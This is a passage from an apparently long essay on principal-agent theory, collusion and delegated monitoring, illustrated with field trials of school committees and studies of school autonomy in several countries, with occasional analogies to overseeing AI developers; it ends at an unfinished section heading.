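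Baliga shows that a principal can sometimes get round this by asking both parties. In the roof example, the school asks the builder and the inspector at the same time whether the inspector has learned that the job is cheap. If their answers differ, it pays neither of them. If both say yes, the builder gets $60,000 and the inspector gets $8,000. If both say no, the builder gets $100,000 and the inspector gets nothing. The inspector can't profit from inventing a finding because the builder won't confirm it. The two also can't profit from hiding a real finding, because the builder's extra $40,000 would give the inspector only $8,000, the same as he would get for telling the truth. On average, the school pays the same as it would with hard evidence.

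The result requires the builder to know what the inspector knows. It shows that honesty is a stable outcome, but silence is stable too. If the inspector expects the builder to say no, he gets nothing whichever answer he gives, so he has no reason to speak up. In AI oversight, a rule that penalised an evaluator every time a developer disagreed with it would probably lead the evaluator to agree with the developer much of the time.

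Other models suggest when and how to monitor:

- Kessler (2000), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that if an overseer can hide evidence but not forge it, sufficiently accurate monitoring can overcome collusion completely, and its frequency doesn't matter. By this logic, a few thorough tests of a model are worth more than many superficial ones.
- Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, assume that nobody can verify the information and that the overseer and the agent can make deals at any time. The overseer is then useful only if the principal appoints him before the agent acts. An evaluator who arrives just before a release would be too late to influence how the developer built the model.

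A principal can also make the side deal harder to reach. Felli and Hortala-Vallve propose compensating a party who walks out of a deal and reports what the negotiations revealed. A developer would be less willing to offer an evaluator contracts in exchange for a mild report if the evaluator could earn more by reporting the offer. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020), in *Sweet Lemons*, show that a principal can in theory eliminate collusion by deliberately giving one colluding party information that the other lacks. For instance, if only the evaluator knew the size of its reward for a finding, the developer wouldn't know how much to offer. These schemes assume that everyone understands the rules and that the principal sticks to them, which would be difficult for a new regulator to ensure.

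### Why delegate monitoring at all

*Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) finds that a principal who is able to monitor the agent herself still gains by delegating the task, even if the overseer has exactly the same monitoring technology.

The difficulty of monitoring in person arises, for example, when a headteacher promises a teacher a bonus for good lessons. Once she has prepared her lessons, he can save time by not visiting the classroom. If he does visit and nobody else sees the lesson, he can save money by calling it poor. The teacher can foresee both, so the promise doesn't motivate her much. An inspector who earns something for visiting and doesn't pay the bonus himself has less reason to cheat her.

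Strausz distinguishes two gains from delegation. The principal can control incentives better and commit to a wider range of pay schemes. Collusion reduces the gain from commitment, but delegation is still worthwhile because the principal controls incentives better. The result depends on the assumptions that only the monitor sees what monitoring reveals and that nobody can commit to monitoring in advance. It therefore applies less to an authority that must by law inspect on a fixed schedule and publish its findings.

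Even a corrupt overseer may be better than none. *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* (Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis, 2017) models a supervisor who cares about both production and kickbacks from the agents. Delegating to him can help a principal who would otherwise be tempted to break her promises of incentive pay, and the best supervisor for her only partly shares her aims. Because this result is about production, it gives little reassurance when the supervisor takes kickbacks for hiding a danger to other people.

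### Inspections and complaints

An overseer can look for problems or wait for someone to report them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, call these "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, the US Congress itself examines a sample of a government agency's activities. With fire alarms, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

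McCubbins and Schwartz argue that members of Congress have good reason to prefer fire alarms to police patrols. Patrols use up time on decisions nobody objects to and can miss the ones that hurt voters, whereas complaints come from people who care about the outcome and do much of the work of finding the problem. A legislature that holds few inspections may therefore still be overseeing agencies. In practice the two methods overlap. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, often in response to an alarm.

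Fire alarms also make collusion more expensive, because the agent may have to silence many people. If 20 employees know about the fault in the AI example and each would gain $1 million by reporting it, the developer would need at least $20 million to buy their silence, twice what hiding the fault is worth. But employees depend on the developer for their jobs, so without legal protection many of them may end up worse off if they report.

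The argument for fire alarms depends on people noticing the harm, being able to trace it to the agent and having a reason to complain truthfully. Political scientists disagree about how much a legislature can learn from such alarms. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that assumes expert officials will systematically mislead legislators and another that assumes oversight is enough to prevent this. Neither assumption seems safe for AI. A competitor may complain about a harmless product, and an overseer who can't check the complaint learns little from it.

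Some AI harms would never prompt a complaint. A woman whom Amazon's hiring system had marked down would have seen only her own rejection, while an inspector with the records of all applicants could have seen the pattern. Complaints are also of little use against a sudden disaster unless an insider warns of it beforehand. Routine inspection therefore seems more important for AI than it was for the agencies McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind, though complaints remain an easy way to learn about visible harms.

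### The board's dilemma

A company board depends on the chief executive for much of its information, and he often influences who sits on it.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) analyses the information problem for a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. His choice about sharing information is much like that of Aghion and Tirole's agent, except that sharing also improves the advice he gets. Suppose good advice is worth 3 to him and he loses 10 if the board overrules him. He will share information only if he expects the board to overrule him at most 30% of the time. A board that would overrule him half the time learns nothing from him and may end up with less influence than one that would do so less often. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

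The result assumes that the chief executive wants advice and that the board can't easily get the information elsewhere. Information rights make a tough board much less dependent on his goodwill. The model is also about what is best for shareholders, and a board friendly enough to suit them may be too friendly for people outside the company, who would suffer some of the harm from an AI accident. Adams (2009) later surveyed directors to find out whether the advisory role encourages chief executives to share information, and the responses suggested that directors differ in how they see their roles. A chief executive may therefore not know how tough a board will be until he has shared information with it.

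In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), Hermalin and Weisbach explained how a board can lose its independence. In their model, the chief executive and the existing directors bargain over his pay and the choice of new directors. His bargaining power comes from being better than anyone who might replace him. After good results, the directors are keen to keep him, and he can use some of that power to get less independent directors appointed. Boards therefore tend to become less independent over a successful chief executive's tenure, and poor results tend to bring in more independent directors.

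The conclusion depends on the chief executive having a say in choosing directors and on the directors judging him by the company's results. For an AI developer, those results are likely to be mostly commercial. If its products sell well, its board may become weaker just as its models become more capable and safety problems more serious. Letting an outside trust choose the directors would reduce this risk, provided the chief executive has no say in who sits on the trust.

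## Field experiments with school committees

Economic theory predicts that overseers who know little, or who gain nothing by acting, will leave the agent in charge. School committees offer a test of this prediction, and they are common. Silberstein reports in the 2023 review essay *Should Communities Be Managing, Governing or Supporting Schools?* that a tenth of the World Bank's education projects between 2000 and 2006 included some form of school-based management. Those projects were worth $1.7 billion in total.

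According to Silberstein, earlier reviews largely agree that committees often get parents more involved and sometimes improve attendance, but don't improve learning on average. Silberstein attributes this partly to the narrow role that governments, officials and teachers leave to the committees, which usually help with the daily running of a school but have little say over its head teacher or curriculum. Results also differ widely between programmes, and randomized trials can help explain why because each trial added something specific to the committees it studied.

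### Information and training in Uttar Pradesh

By 2001, every village in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had a Village Education Committee, which consisted of three parents, the head teacher and the head of the village government. Local officials nominated the parents. The committee could visit the school, inspect its records and complain to higher authorities. It could ask for money to hire an extra teacher from the community and refuse to renew that teacher's contract, and it had about $170 a year to spend on the school. But its only power over the regular teachers was to complain about them, and the district authorities decided whether it got the money for an extra teacher.

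*Pitfalls of Participatory Programs* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2008) reports a 2005 survey of 280 villages in one district. When asked whether their village had a committee that dealt with education, 92% of households didn't know of one, and only 3% could name a member. The researchers also interviewed 1,029 people whom headmasters had named as committee members. A quarter of them said they weren't members, even when the interviewer asked about the committee by name. Only 3.6% mentioned the right to request an extra teacher, probably the committee's most important power.

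Parents were also too optimistic about their children's reading. Among children aged 7 to 14, 15% couldn't recognise a letter and only 39% could read a simple story. Two-thirds of the parents whose children couldn't read at all thought their children could at least read letters. Teachers were absent about a quarter of the time.

Pratham, a large Indian education charity, then tried three ways to get villagers involved. The researchers randomly assigned 65 villages to each method and left 85 as a comparison group.

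- Some villages held neighbourhood discussions and a village-wide meeting about the school and the committee's powers. Pratham's staff also gave each committee member a pamphlet about the role and talked it through.
- Others did all of this and also tested their own children in reading and arithmetic. The villagers turned the results into a report card and discussed it at the meeting.
- In the remaining villages, Pratham added four days of training for volunteers who wanted to teach reading outside school hours.

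The meetings were well attended, averaging 108 people in villages of about 360 households. Yet in the spring of 2006, only 7% of parents in these villages knew that the committee existed, compared with 4% in the comparison group. Committee members knew more about their role than members in the comparison villages, but only because knowledge had declined there. Members complained no more often than before, parents visited schools no more often, and teachers' attendance didn't improve. Neither the meetings nor the report cards had any effect on reading or arithmetic.

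The one sign of action was in the villages that made report cards without training volunteers, where schools ended up with about 20% more of the extra teachers than in the comparison group. But committee members said they had done nothing about hiring, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the village head may have hired the teachers without telling the rest of the committee. If so, the committee's main power was real, but the village head was using it alone.

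Volunteers started reading classes in 55 of the 65 villages where Pratham offered training, and almost 7,500 children enrolled. Only 8% of children in those villages attended, so the average gain across a village was small. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that attending made a child who couldn't read anything at the start 60 percentage points more likely to recognise letters a year later. The estimate assumes that the programme affected reading only through the classes.

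The classes suggest that villagers cared about reading and that the children could be taught. A likely explanation for the difference between the classes and the committees is that volunteers could act alone. A volunteer needed only a place to teach, while parents on the committee who wanted to put pressure on a regular teacher needed support from other parents and then a response from the district. The head teacher also sat on the committee with them. However, the final survey took place about three to seven months after the meetings, which may have been too early to see the results of a slow complaint.

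### Money and management training in The Gambia and Niger

Committees may also fail because they have no money and don't know how to run a school. *Parental Human Capital and Effective School Management* (Blimpo, Evans and Lahire, 2015) tested both explanations in 273 Gambian primary schools. One group received a grant of about $500 and thorough management training for principals, teachers and community members, who also drew up a plan for their school. A second group received the grant alone, and a third received neither. The school's management committee and a regional education office both had to approve any spending.

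After three to four years, the grant alone had not changed attendance or test scores. In the schools that also had training, teacher absence fell by about 3 percentage points from 13%, and pupil absence fell by nearly 5 points from 24%. Blimpo and colleagues found no effect on test scores in these schools either.

The trial's finding of no effect doesn't rule out a modest gain or loss. If the programme brought weaker pupils back to class, they would have lowered the average score and hidden some of the benefit. After allowing for this, Blimpo and colleagues estimate that the effect on mathematics was between −0.19 and 0.17 standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of scores in a population, and a gain of 0.17 would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile.

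Better attendance may not have helped much because the teaching itself was poor. Gambian teachers who took a test of sixth-grade material did badly on it, and a committee that can get teachers into the classroom may still be unable to improve what they know. Many schools also taught separate groups of children in the morning and afternoon, which left less than 80% of the recommended teaching time.

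The overseers' education may also matter. Blimpo and colleagues estimate that the full programme improved learning only in districts where at least 45% of adults could read. It also did worse where more committee members had no formal education. But literacy was not randomly assigned, and the World Economic Forum's *Why school management matters* (2015) notes that it could be a proxy for socio-economic status. Richer districts may have other advantages that help children learn.

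*Willing but Unable* (Beasley and Huillery, 2015) studies school committees in Niger that had even less influence. The country introduced them in 2006 into a school system that the ministry ran centrally, with almost no role for local people. The committees' formal duties included managing money and supplies and monitoring teachers' attendance. But 70% of people aged 15 to 44 had no education, and Beasley and Huillery argue, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, that parents had little real authority over teachers.

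The trial covered 1,000 schools, and a randomly chosen half received a grant controlled by the school committee. The grant averaged $209 per school, about three times as much per pupil as schools usually raised in a year. All the committees had already received training, so the trial measured the effect of money on trained committees.

Parents attended more meetings, took on more responsibilities and kept up their own contributions to the school. But the typical community still didn't supervise teachers' attendance, which fell slightly, and test scores didn't change. Committees spent more on buildings, but also on school festivals, playground equipment and farming projects that were probably meant to make a profit.

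Beasley and Huillery found that committees whose members were educated or had experience in another community organisation checked teachers' attendance more often after the grant arrived, but teachers didn't come to school more. In schools with only one teacher, committees spent more on things that benefited the teacher directly, and the teacher's attendance improved. Beasley and Huillery conclude that teachers may respond better to parents who act as allies than as opponents.

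This is a reasonable interpretation, though the money may also have worked as a reward. Either way, a committee that relies on a teacher's goodwill has less reason to report what the teacher does wrong, which can lead to collusion. The differences between types of school are weaker evidence than the main results, because small rural schools differ from others in many ways.

The evaluation can't show what would have happened over a longer period, because the main survey took place only a few months after the grants arrived and the study ended after a coup in 2009. The published version, *Willing but Unable?* (Beasley and Huillery, 2017), therefore describes short-term responses.

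### Elections and stronger allies in Indonesia and Burkina Faso

If a committee lacks influence, a possible remedy is to give it a mandate from voters or an alliance with a more powerful body. Indonesia needed some such remedy, because a 2002 decree had asked school committees to advise schools and involve the community without giving them any formal power to hold school managers to account. Pradhan, Suryadarma and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Educational Quality through Enhancing Community Participation*, ran a trial in 520 rural primary schools in Central Java and Yogyakarta. A comparison group of 100 schools received nothing. The other 420 committees received a grant, and many of them also received one or more of three further measures:

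- Training: four committee members spent two days learning about planning, budgets and ways to support good teaching. It cost about $360 per school.
- Elections: parents and other villagers chose committee members, who had often owed their places to the school's management. This cost about $174 per school.
- Links to the village council: the committee met the principal and then the council, a more powerful local body, and the three agreed in writing on ways to improve education. This cost about $125 per school.

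The full grant was about $870, but only the first $326 arrived before the final survey.

The links to the village council, the cheapest measure, had the clearest effect on learning. They raised Indonesian language scores by 0.17 standard deviations, or 0.22 when schools also held elections. The grant, the training and the elections didn't raise average scores on their own. There was no overall effect on mathematics, although the final test seems to have been so hard that many pupils got similar low marks.

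The committees gained little from the links. Neither principals nor teachers considered them more effective afterwards, and interviews in a few schools suggested that the council and the school's management mostly dealt with each other directly. Some villages introduced evening study hours, when households turned off their televisions and gaming shops closed. Pradhan and colleagues think such measures are the most likely reason for the better scores. The programme was supposed to strengthen the committee, but it seems to have bypassed it and worked through people who already had authority in the village.

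Elections had mixed effects on effort. Family members spent 80 more minutes a week helping a child study, and teachers reported working about 0.6 hours more per day. But when researchers visited, the share of classrooms with a teacher present was 5 percentage points lower. Pradhan and colleagues found that teachers spent the extra hours mainly on preparing lessons, which may explain the difference, but the visits are still a good reason not to rely on teachers' own reports of their effort. Only 48% of the schools that should have held a full election did so, and some existing committees and principals resisted changes to the membership.

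The positive results should be read with some caution because the researchers made seven comparisons between groups of schools, each on two tests and many other outcomes. A few of so many comparisons would look positive by chance. A later ministry document recommended the trial's election process for school committees, even though elections alone had not improved learning.

*Democracy and Human Capital*, an undated draft by Sawada, Aida and colleagues, reports a test of elected school committees that received no grant, in a province of Burkina Faso. In the 2009–10 school year, 138 schools chosen by lot were offered a committee, and 132 had to wait another year. Villagers elected the members by secret ballot, and the committees could then make changes in the school, typically building toilets for girls, arranging lunches or finding housing for teachers.

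On unannounced visits, teacher attendance was 7.6 percentage points higher in schools with an elected committee. The share of schools that provided meals with food from the community rose by 6.8 points, and the share of children with very low weight fell by 4.7 points. Elected committees had no effect on enrolment, repeated grades or test scores, though the tests took place only six months after the elections.

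This is the best result for teachers' attendance among the trials that offered neither pay nor penalties, but it doesn't show that voting was the cause. The comparison schools didn't have an unelected version of the same committee, so the trial can't separate the effect of electing a committee from the effect of having one. Teachers may also have come more often because someone found them housing. The comparison schools got their own committees the following year, so the trial couldn't compare the two groups after that.

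The committees in Burkina Faso also show that parents may want something different from what researchers measure. Food may have been more urgent to them than reading. A committee that uses its influence to provide lunches is serving its principal, the parents, even if test scores stay the same.

### Assessment without consequences in Madhya Pradesh

The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh focused on getting much better information. Its government worked with Ark, a London education charity, on a programme that sent assessors to rate each school and then produced a plan for improving it. Officials were supposed to follow up with regular visits, and parents' representatives were supposed to take part. Senior officials could see the ratings online. But the programme deliberately avoided confrontation, and neither teachers nor officials faced any formal consequence if nothing improved.

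Muralidharan and Singh (2020), in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?*, evaluated the programme in 1,774 schools, which they and the government randomly chose from 11,235. Assessors completed assessments in 93% of these schools. Their ratings helped predict later test scores and teacher absence, even after accounting for pupils' past results. The ratings were also harsh, placing 91% of schools below the required standard.

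The work effectively stopped once teachers and officials had filed the improvement plans. Officials didn't visit the assessed schools more often or change what they inspected, and the school management committees didn't become more active. A third of teachers were absent, just as in the comparison schools. Learning was no better after three to four months or after 15 to 18 months, and the trial was large enough to rule out gains above roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. In interviews, teachers and officials described the programme mainly as a data-collection exercise.

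Muralidharan and Singh take the harsh ratings as a sign that assessors and schools didn't collude much. Collusion theory suggests that schools may simply have had little reason to pay or persuade an assessor to hide a bad rating, because a bad rating had no consequences for them. The honest ratings therefore don't show whether the same assessors would remain honest if salaries or jobs depended on their reports.

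The programme expanded anyway. When Muralidharan and Singh presented their findings, the state had already planned to extend it to about 25,000 schools, and a similar national programme has since reached more than 600,000. Completed assessments and uploaded plans made it look successful. The researchers later compared schools in the state's expansion with similar schools outside it and again found no effect on learning. This comparison is less reliable than the original trial because the schools were not randomly assigned, but it gives no sign that time or practice had fixed the problem. A regulator could similarly mistake the number of safety assessments AI developers file for evidence that its oversight is working.

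### Power over teachers in Kenya and remote Indonesia

Few of these committees could do much to a teacher who stayed at home. Two older Kenyan trials, which Banerjee and colleagues summarise, suggest that even a little more power may not help if the wrong person has to use it. In one, researchers encouraged school committees to report on teachers' performance to the district authorities, and absence hardly changed. In the other, head teachers received money to reward teachers who attended regularly and could spend anything left over on the school, but they nearly always paid teachers the reward whether or not they had earned it. The head teachers knew who had attended and could withhold the money, but they had to go on working with the teachers they were supposed to penalise.

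In an experiment in Kenya by Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2015), school committees received money to hire an extra teacher on a short contract and could decide whether to renew it. Half of these committees, chosen at random, also received a day of training that explained their rights. The regular teachers remained civil servants whom the committees couldn't dismiss.

Blimpo and colleagues report that regular teachers worked less once an extra teacher arrived, but that the drop was much smaller where the community monitored them. Banerjee and colleagues explain that regular teachers had been pressing the newcomers to take their classes, and that training helped because they did so less often when the committee knew its rights. Pradhan and colleagues report that the gains were largest in the schools with trained committees, at 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics.

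Regular teachers also tried to benefit from the hiring. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer found that about a third of the new jobs went to relatives of existing teachers, and that the training reduced this share. So the parents' right to hire wasn't secure until someone made sure they used it.

Committees in Kenya and Uttar Pradesh had similar powers, including the power to decline to renew an extra teacher's contract. But in Kenya the money was already available and the committee had a specific appointment to make, while in Uttar Pradesh the committee first had to persuade the district to pay, and hardly any member knew that it could ask. The Kenyan result also can't be attributed to the committees' power alone, because the programme added a teacher to schools with very large classes.

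In a later Kenyan trial, Bold and colleagues tested whether contract teachers would still help if the government ran the programme. Some schools received a contract teacher through an international charity and others through the government, on the same terms. Test scores rose in the charity's schools but not in the government's. Delays and political opposition affected the government's version, and its teachers may have had good reason to expect permanent jobs whatever they did, in which case a committee could not discipline them by threatening not to renew their contracts.

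Gaduh, Pradhan, Priebe and Susanti tested penalties that depended less on anyone having the courage to impose them. In remote parts of Indonesia, schools and communities agreed on standards for teachers. A committee of local people then scored teachers against these standards and shared the results at public meetings. Some schools did only this. In others, a low score also reduced the allowance that teachers receive for working in a remote area. In a third group, the allowance depended instead on attendance, which a tamper-proof camera recorded.

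Learning improved in all three groups, and most in the schools with cameras. One likely reason is that a committee member may find it hard to cut a neighbour's pay based on a personal judgement, and the teacher can dispute the score. A dated photograph is much harder to dispute. The results fit the theory's distinction between hard and soft information, although attendance, unlike good teaching, is unusually easy to photograph.

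### What the committees needed

The table shows what overseers in each trial could check and what they could do about it. "None added" means the trial gave the committee no new power, though the committee may already have had some on paper.

| Trial | What the trial added | Information that overseers could check | Penalty for poor work | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh, 280 villages (Banerjee and colleagues) | Meetings, report cards, volunteer training | Children's test results, in villages with report cards | None added; the committee could already drop an extra teacher | No change in schools; volunteer classes taught children to read |
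| The Gambia, 273 schools (Blimpo and colleagues) | Grant, with or without training | None added | None added | With training, less absence; no clear effect on scores |
| Niger, 1,000 schools (Beasley and Huillery) | Grant | None added | None added | More active parents; slightly lower teacher attendance; no effect on scores |
| Indonesia, 520 schools (Pradhan and colleagues) | Grant, training, elections, links to the village council | None added | None added | Language scores up 0.17 with links and 0.22 with links and elections |
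| Burkina Faso, 270 schools (Sawada and colleagues) | Elected committee | None added | None reported | Teacher attendance up 7.6 points; no effect on scores after six months |
| Madhya Pradesh, 1,774 treated schools (Muralidharan and Singh) | Assessments and improvement plans | Detailed school ratings | None | No change in oversight, attendance or scores |
| Kenya (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer) | Money to hire a teacher, with or without training | Trained committees monitored teachers | Non-renewal of the extra teacher's contract | Higher scores, especially with training |
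| Kenya (Bold and colleagues) | Contract teachers from a charity or the government | Not the main difference between the groups | Non-renewal, but less believable in the government's version | Higher scores with the charity only |
| Remote Indonesia (Gaduh and colleagues) | Community scores, with or without pay at stake | Community scores or camera records | Reduced allowance in two of three groups | Higher scores in all groups, most with cameras |

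These trials may show that formal powers work only when overseers also have information they can verify and a sanction they can use. In Madhya Pradesh, excellent information had no effect without consequences. Trained committees in Kenya had both verifiable information and a usable sanction, and they did well. The strongest support comes from the trial in remote Indonesia, where schools did better when the penalty depended on a reliable record from cameras.

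Formal sanctions are evidently not the only thing that can influence teachers. Linking school committees to village councils improved learning, though it gave no one new penalties to impose or new data about teachers. Attendance improved in The Gambia after training and in Burkina Faso after elections. In remote Indonesia, scoring teachers publicly had some effect even with no money at stake, perhaps because teachers cared what their neighbours thought.

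Giving overseers both information and a formal sanction isn't enough either. In the report-card villages of Uttar Pradesh, parents learned how badly their children read, and the committee had the right not to renew the extra teacher's contract, but those teachers' attendance didn't improve. The committee would have had to act against someone from the village who probably had friends there, and few parents knew the committee existed. Penalties were also ineffective in the cases of Kenya's head teachers and the government's contract teachers.

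The results better fit a more modest conclusion, that powers matter when a person or group able to influence the school has a reason to use those powers and doesn't need many others to cooperate. The person or group may be a volunteer, a village council or a committee with money for a specific job. This explanation is less certain than the individual results because it was formed after the trials. It would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the outcome of a new trial.

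The trials also measured different things. Monitoring can get a teacher to attend, but learning also depends on factors such as whether she knows the subject and tries to teach the children who are behind. The trials in The Gambia and Burkina Faso both improved attendance without any clear effect on test scores. So if oversight gets an agent to meet a visible requirement, that is weak evidence that the agent is also doing better at what the principal wants.

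Other differences could account for some of the pattern. The surveys in Niger and Uttar Pradesh came within months, while The Gambia's came after years. Charities ran some programmes, and ministries ran others that had to work at a much larger scale. Only comparisons within a trial, such as trained against untrained committees in Kenya, are randomised. Sanctions were not randomly assigned across countries, so comparing Kenya with Madhya Pradesh is no better than an observational study with very few cases.

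## Observational studies of school autonomy in law and in practice

The school trials mostly measured how strengthening a committee affected teachers and pupils, while some observational studies look at who makes the decisions. Researchers establish what the rules allow a school to decide, ask people in the school what they decide in practice, and compare both with test scores. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the rules give a school's formal authority, and the survey answers are an attempt to estimate its real authority.

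### Measuring autonomy in practice

The simplest measure of a school's autonomy in practice is the share of decisions it makes itself. A researcher lists decisions, such as hiring a teacher or choosing a textbook, and asks who makes each one. If the staff and the school council say they make 12 out of 20, the school scores 60%, whatever its legal status. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts decisions in a similar way for whole school systems. *Can Decentralization Improve Philippine Education?* (King, 2025) describes the OECD's survey of about a hundred decisions on teaching, staff, planning and resources. Across 36 countries and economies, lower secondary schools make about a third of these decisions and central governments another third. Local and regional authorities make most of the rest or share them with other levels.

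*Does School Decentralization Raise Student Outcomes?* (Gunnarsson, Orazem and colleagues, 2004) analysed a 1997 survey of primary schools in ten Latin American countries. School heads rated their school's autonomy in eight areas as none (1), some (2) or high (3).

| Area | Average answer | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring personnel | 1.70 | 0.55 |
| Allocating the budget | 1.86 | 0.59 |
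| Choosing textbooks and materials | 2.32 | 0.50 |
| Admissions, suspensions and expulsions | 2.39 | 0.44 |
| Setting rules on discipline | 2.54 | 0.58 |
| Setting priorities in the curriculum | 2.55 | 0.62 |
| Extracurricular activities | 2.68 | 0.51 |
| Moving pupils up a grade | 2.77 | 0.26 |

The index is a weighted sum of the answers. A school with no autonomy in any area would score 4.05, and one with high autonomy in every area would score 12.15. The average score was 9.34.

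The weights come from a statistical method that gives more weight to answers that correlate with the others, so they don't reflect how important each power is. Extracurricular activities count almost as much as hiring. A school with no say over hiring but high autonomy in everything else would score 11.05, well above average, but its head could do little about a teacher who didn't come to work. Measuring autonomy as the simple share of decisions a school makes has the same weakness.

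Surveys can also miss rubber-stamping. If a council signs whatever the head gives it, the head and the council may both truthfully tell an interviewer that the council makes the decision. People may also overstate their influence, out of pride or because they know what the ministry expects to hear. In the Latin American data, Cuban schools reported unusually high autonomy even though Cuba had the region's most centrally directed economy. Gunnarsson and colleagues cite this as a sign that local choice matters more than central rules, but they also left Cuba out of their main analysis because they considered its data unreliable. Unreliable data seems the more plausible explanation.

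They found that only 5% of the variation in autonomy was between countries, while 95% was between schools in the same country. Gunnarsson, Orazem and colleagues (2012), in *Does Local School Control Raise Student Outcomes?*, report a similar pattern for eight countries. They conclude that local authority is largely a local choice, which national rules influence only modestly. This conclusion is probably too strong, because the sample included private schools, which may have more legal freedom than public ones in the same country, and because careless answers also show up as variation between schools. But the pattern would be hard to explain if national law settled who decides.

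### Nicaragua's autonomous schools

In 1993, Nicaragua's education ministry began a programme that gave each participating school public money and a local board to manage it. Arcia and Belli write in *School autonomy in Nicaragua* that the board in principle had full authority over the budget and could hire and fire the teachers and the head. Gershberg notes that nearly ten years passed before a law supported the reform. For most of that time, schools got their formal autonomy from the ministry's programme rather than from a statute.

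King and Özler (2001), as summarised by Gunnarsson and colleagues, compared school autonomy on paper with autonomy in practice. Schools that the ministry had scheduled for the autonomy reform did no better than other schools, but pupils did significantly better in schools that actually made their own decisions.

Better schools may be more likely to use their powers, so these results don't establish that formal authority is useless or that real authority improves learning. An invented example shows how this difference alone could produce the same results. Suppose ordinary schools have an average score of 50, and so do the reformed schools before the reform. Only 40% of the reformed schools use their new powers. These schools already averaged 53, and the rest averaged 48. If the powers have no effect, the reformed schools still average 50, and those that use their powers are still 5 points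 ahead of those that don't.

Suppose instead that all the schools started at 50 and that using the powers raises a school's score by 5 points. The schools that use them are again 5 points ahead, but the reformed schools now average 52. The comparison by legal status can therefore distinguish the two cases, provided the reformed schools didn't differ from the others at the start and the study is large enough to detect a 2-point difference. King and Özler's finding of no difference by legal status fits the no-effect case slightly better, but a gain that small could easily go undetected in a modest study.

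The schools probably differed from the start. Gunnarsson and colleagues report that Nicaragua gave autonomy to better-performing schools first. Good results may also lead officials to leave a school alone, in which case learning would cause autonomy in practice rather than result from it.

### Correcting for who takes up power in Latin America

Gunnarsson and colleagues developed a model of why capable schools take up their powers. A school that follows the central plan achieves a quality of 1 without any management effort. A school that manages itself achieves

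q = ha − w(a)

where h is the head's ability, a is the effort the head puts into managing, and w(a) is what the school loses because that effort takes the head away from other work. If w(a) is a²/2, for example, the best choice of effort equals h, and the quality is h²/2. A head with an ability of 2 achieves a quality of 2 and will choose autonomy. A head with an ability of 1 would achieve only 0.5 and will stay with the central plan. Autonomous schools therefore look better than others, but a ministry that forced every school to manage itself would halve the quality of the weaker one.

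To allow for this, Gunnarsson and colleagues predicted each school's autonomy and parental participation from factors such as national laws and the head's training and experience, then related test scores to the predicted levels instead of the reported ones. The table shows how much higher test scores were in schools with the most autonomy or participation than in those with the least, with other measured characteristics held constant.

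| | Maths, uncorrected | Maths, corrected | Language, uncorrected | Language, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School autonomy | about +4% | −13% | about +4% | −12% |
| Parental participation | +6% | +25% | −5% | +13% |

The correction assumes that laws and heads' backgrounds don't affect test scores in other ways, but an experienced head may well help pupils learn regardless of the school's autonomy. Gunnarsson and colleagues repeated the analysis without the heads' characteristics, and autonomy still had a negative effect and participation a positive one. But that version relies on laws and political conditions that vary only between ten countries, which also differ in many other ways. Oddly, schools also reported more autonomy where the law gave staffing decisions to more central authorities. These problems make it unwise to believe that autonomy lowers scores by 13%, but the study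 does give good reason to doubt that the uncorrected advantage of 4% was due to autonomy.

The result for parents is more encouraging. Gunnarsson and colleagues suggest that it changed after correction because parents may get involved when a school is doing badly, which would hide the benefit of their participation in a simple comparison. But the study measures participation by two teacher ratings, of parents' participation in school activities and of their interest in the child's development. Neither rating measures whether parents could decide anything, so a mother who checks homework every evening but has never met the head could count as highly involved.

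### Parents as employers in El Salvador

Parents had much clearer powers in El Salvador's EDUCO programme, which began in 1991. *A Comparative Analysis of School-Based Management In Central America* explains that many rural communities had already set up and run their own schools during the civil war. The government recognised these schools and opened similar ones, so in some villages the formal authority came after the real authority. An association of local people received the school's money and hired the teachers. *Evaluating the impact of closing a community managed schools programme* (Flórez, Moore and colleagues, 2015) reports that teachers had one-year contracts, and that a committee of parents reviewed their work before deciding whether to renew the contracts. EDUCO grew to more than 2,000 schools, a third of the country's total.

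Jimenez and Sawada (1999), in *Do Community-Managed Schools Work?*, compared pupils in EDUCO schools with pupils in traditional ones. After allowing for family background, school resources and how pupils ended up in each type of school, they found that EDUCO pupils had better language skills and fewer absences. In *Does Community Management Help Keep Children in Schools?* (2014), they found that EDUCO pupils were also more likely to continue their schooling.

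At least 18 countries sent teams to study EDUCO. In *El Programa EDUCO, las Evaluaciones de Impacto y la Economía Política*, Edwards and Loucel (2016) review the six impact studies behind the programme's reputation and argue that the studies didn't justify the claims of significant effects. They also object that the World Bank produced the evaluations and then used them to promote the policy abroad. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the evaluations closely, but it doesn't make their estimates wrong. The more direct problem is that the schools weren't assigned at random, so villages that could organise a school during a war may have differed from their neighbours in ways no survey captured.

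In 2010, a newly elected government decided to end the programme, and parents lost their power over teachers. Flórez and colleagues compared trends from 2005 to 2012 in former EDUCO schools with those in other schools, 3,755 schools in all. They found no statistically significant effect on the rate at which pupils advanced through school. Interviews with teachers, heads and committee members in a separate set of 40 schools suggested that teachers were absent more often after the change.

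If parents' control over contracts had strongly affected pupils' progress, that progress should have declined somewhat. But the data cover only about two years after the decision, and test results were too sparse to use as the main outcome. Flórez and colleagues also caution that ending a programme may have a different effect from starting one. Teachers who had worked under parents' supervision for years could have kept some of their habits.

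### More freedom for school heads in Chicago

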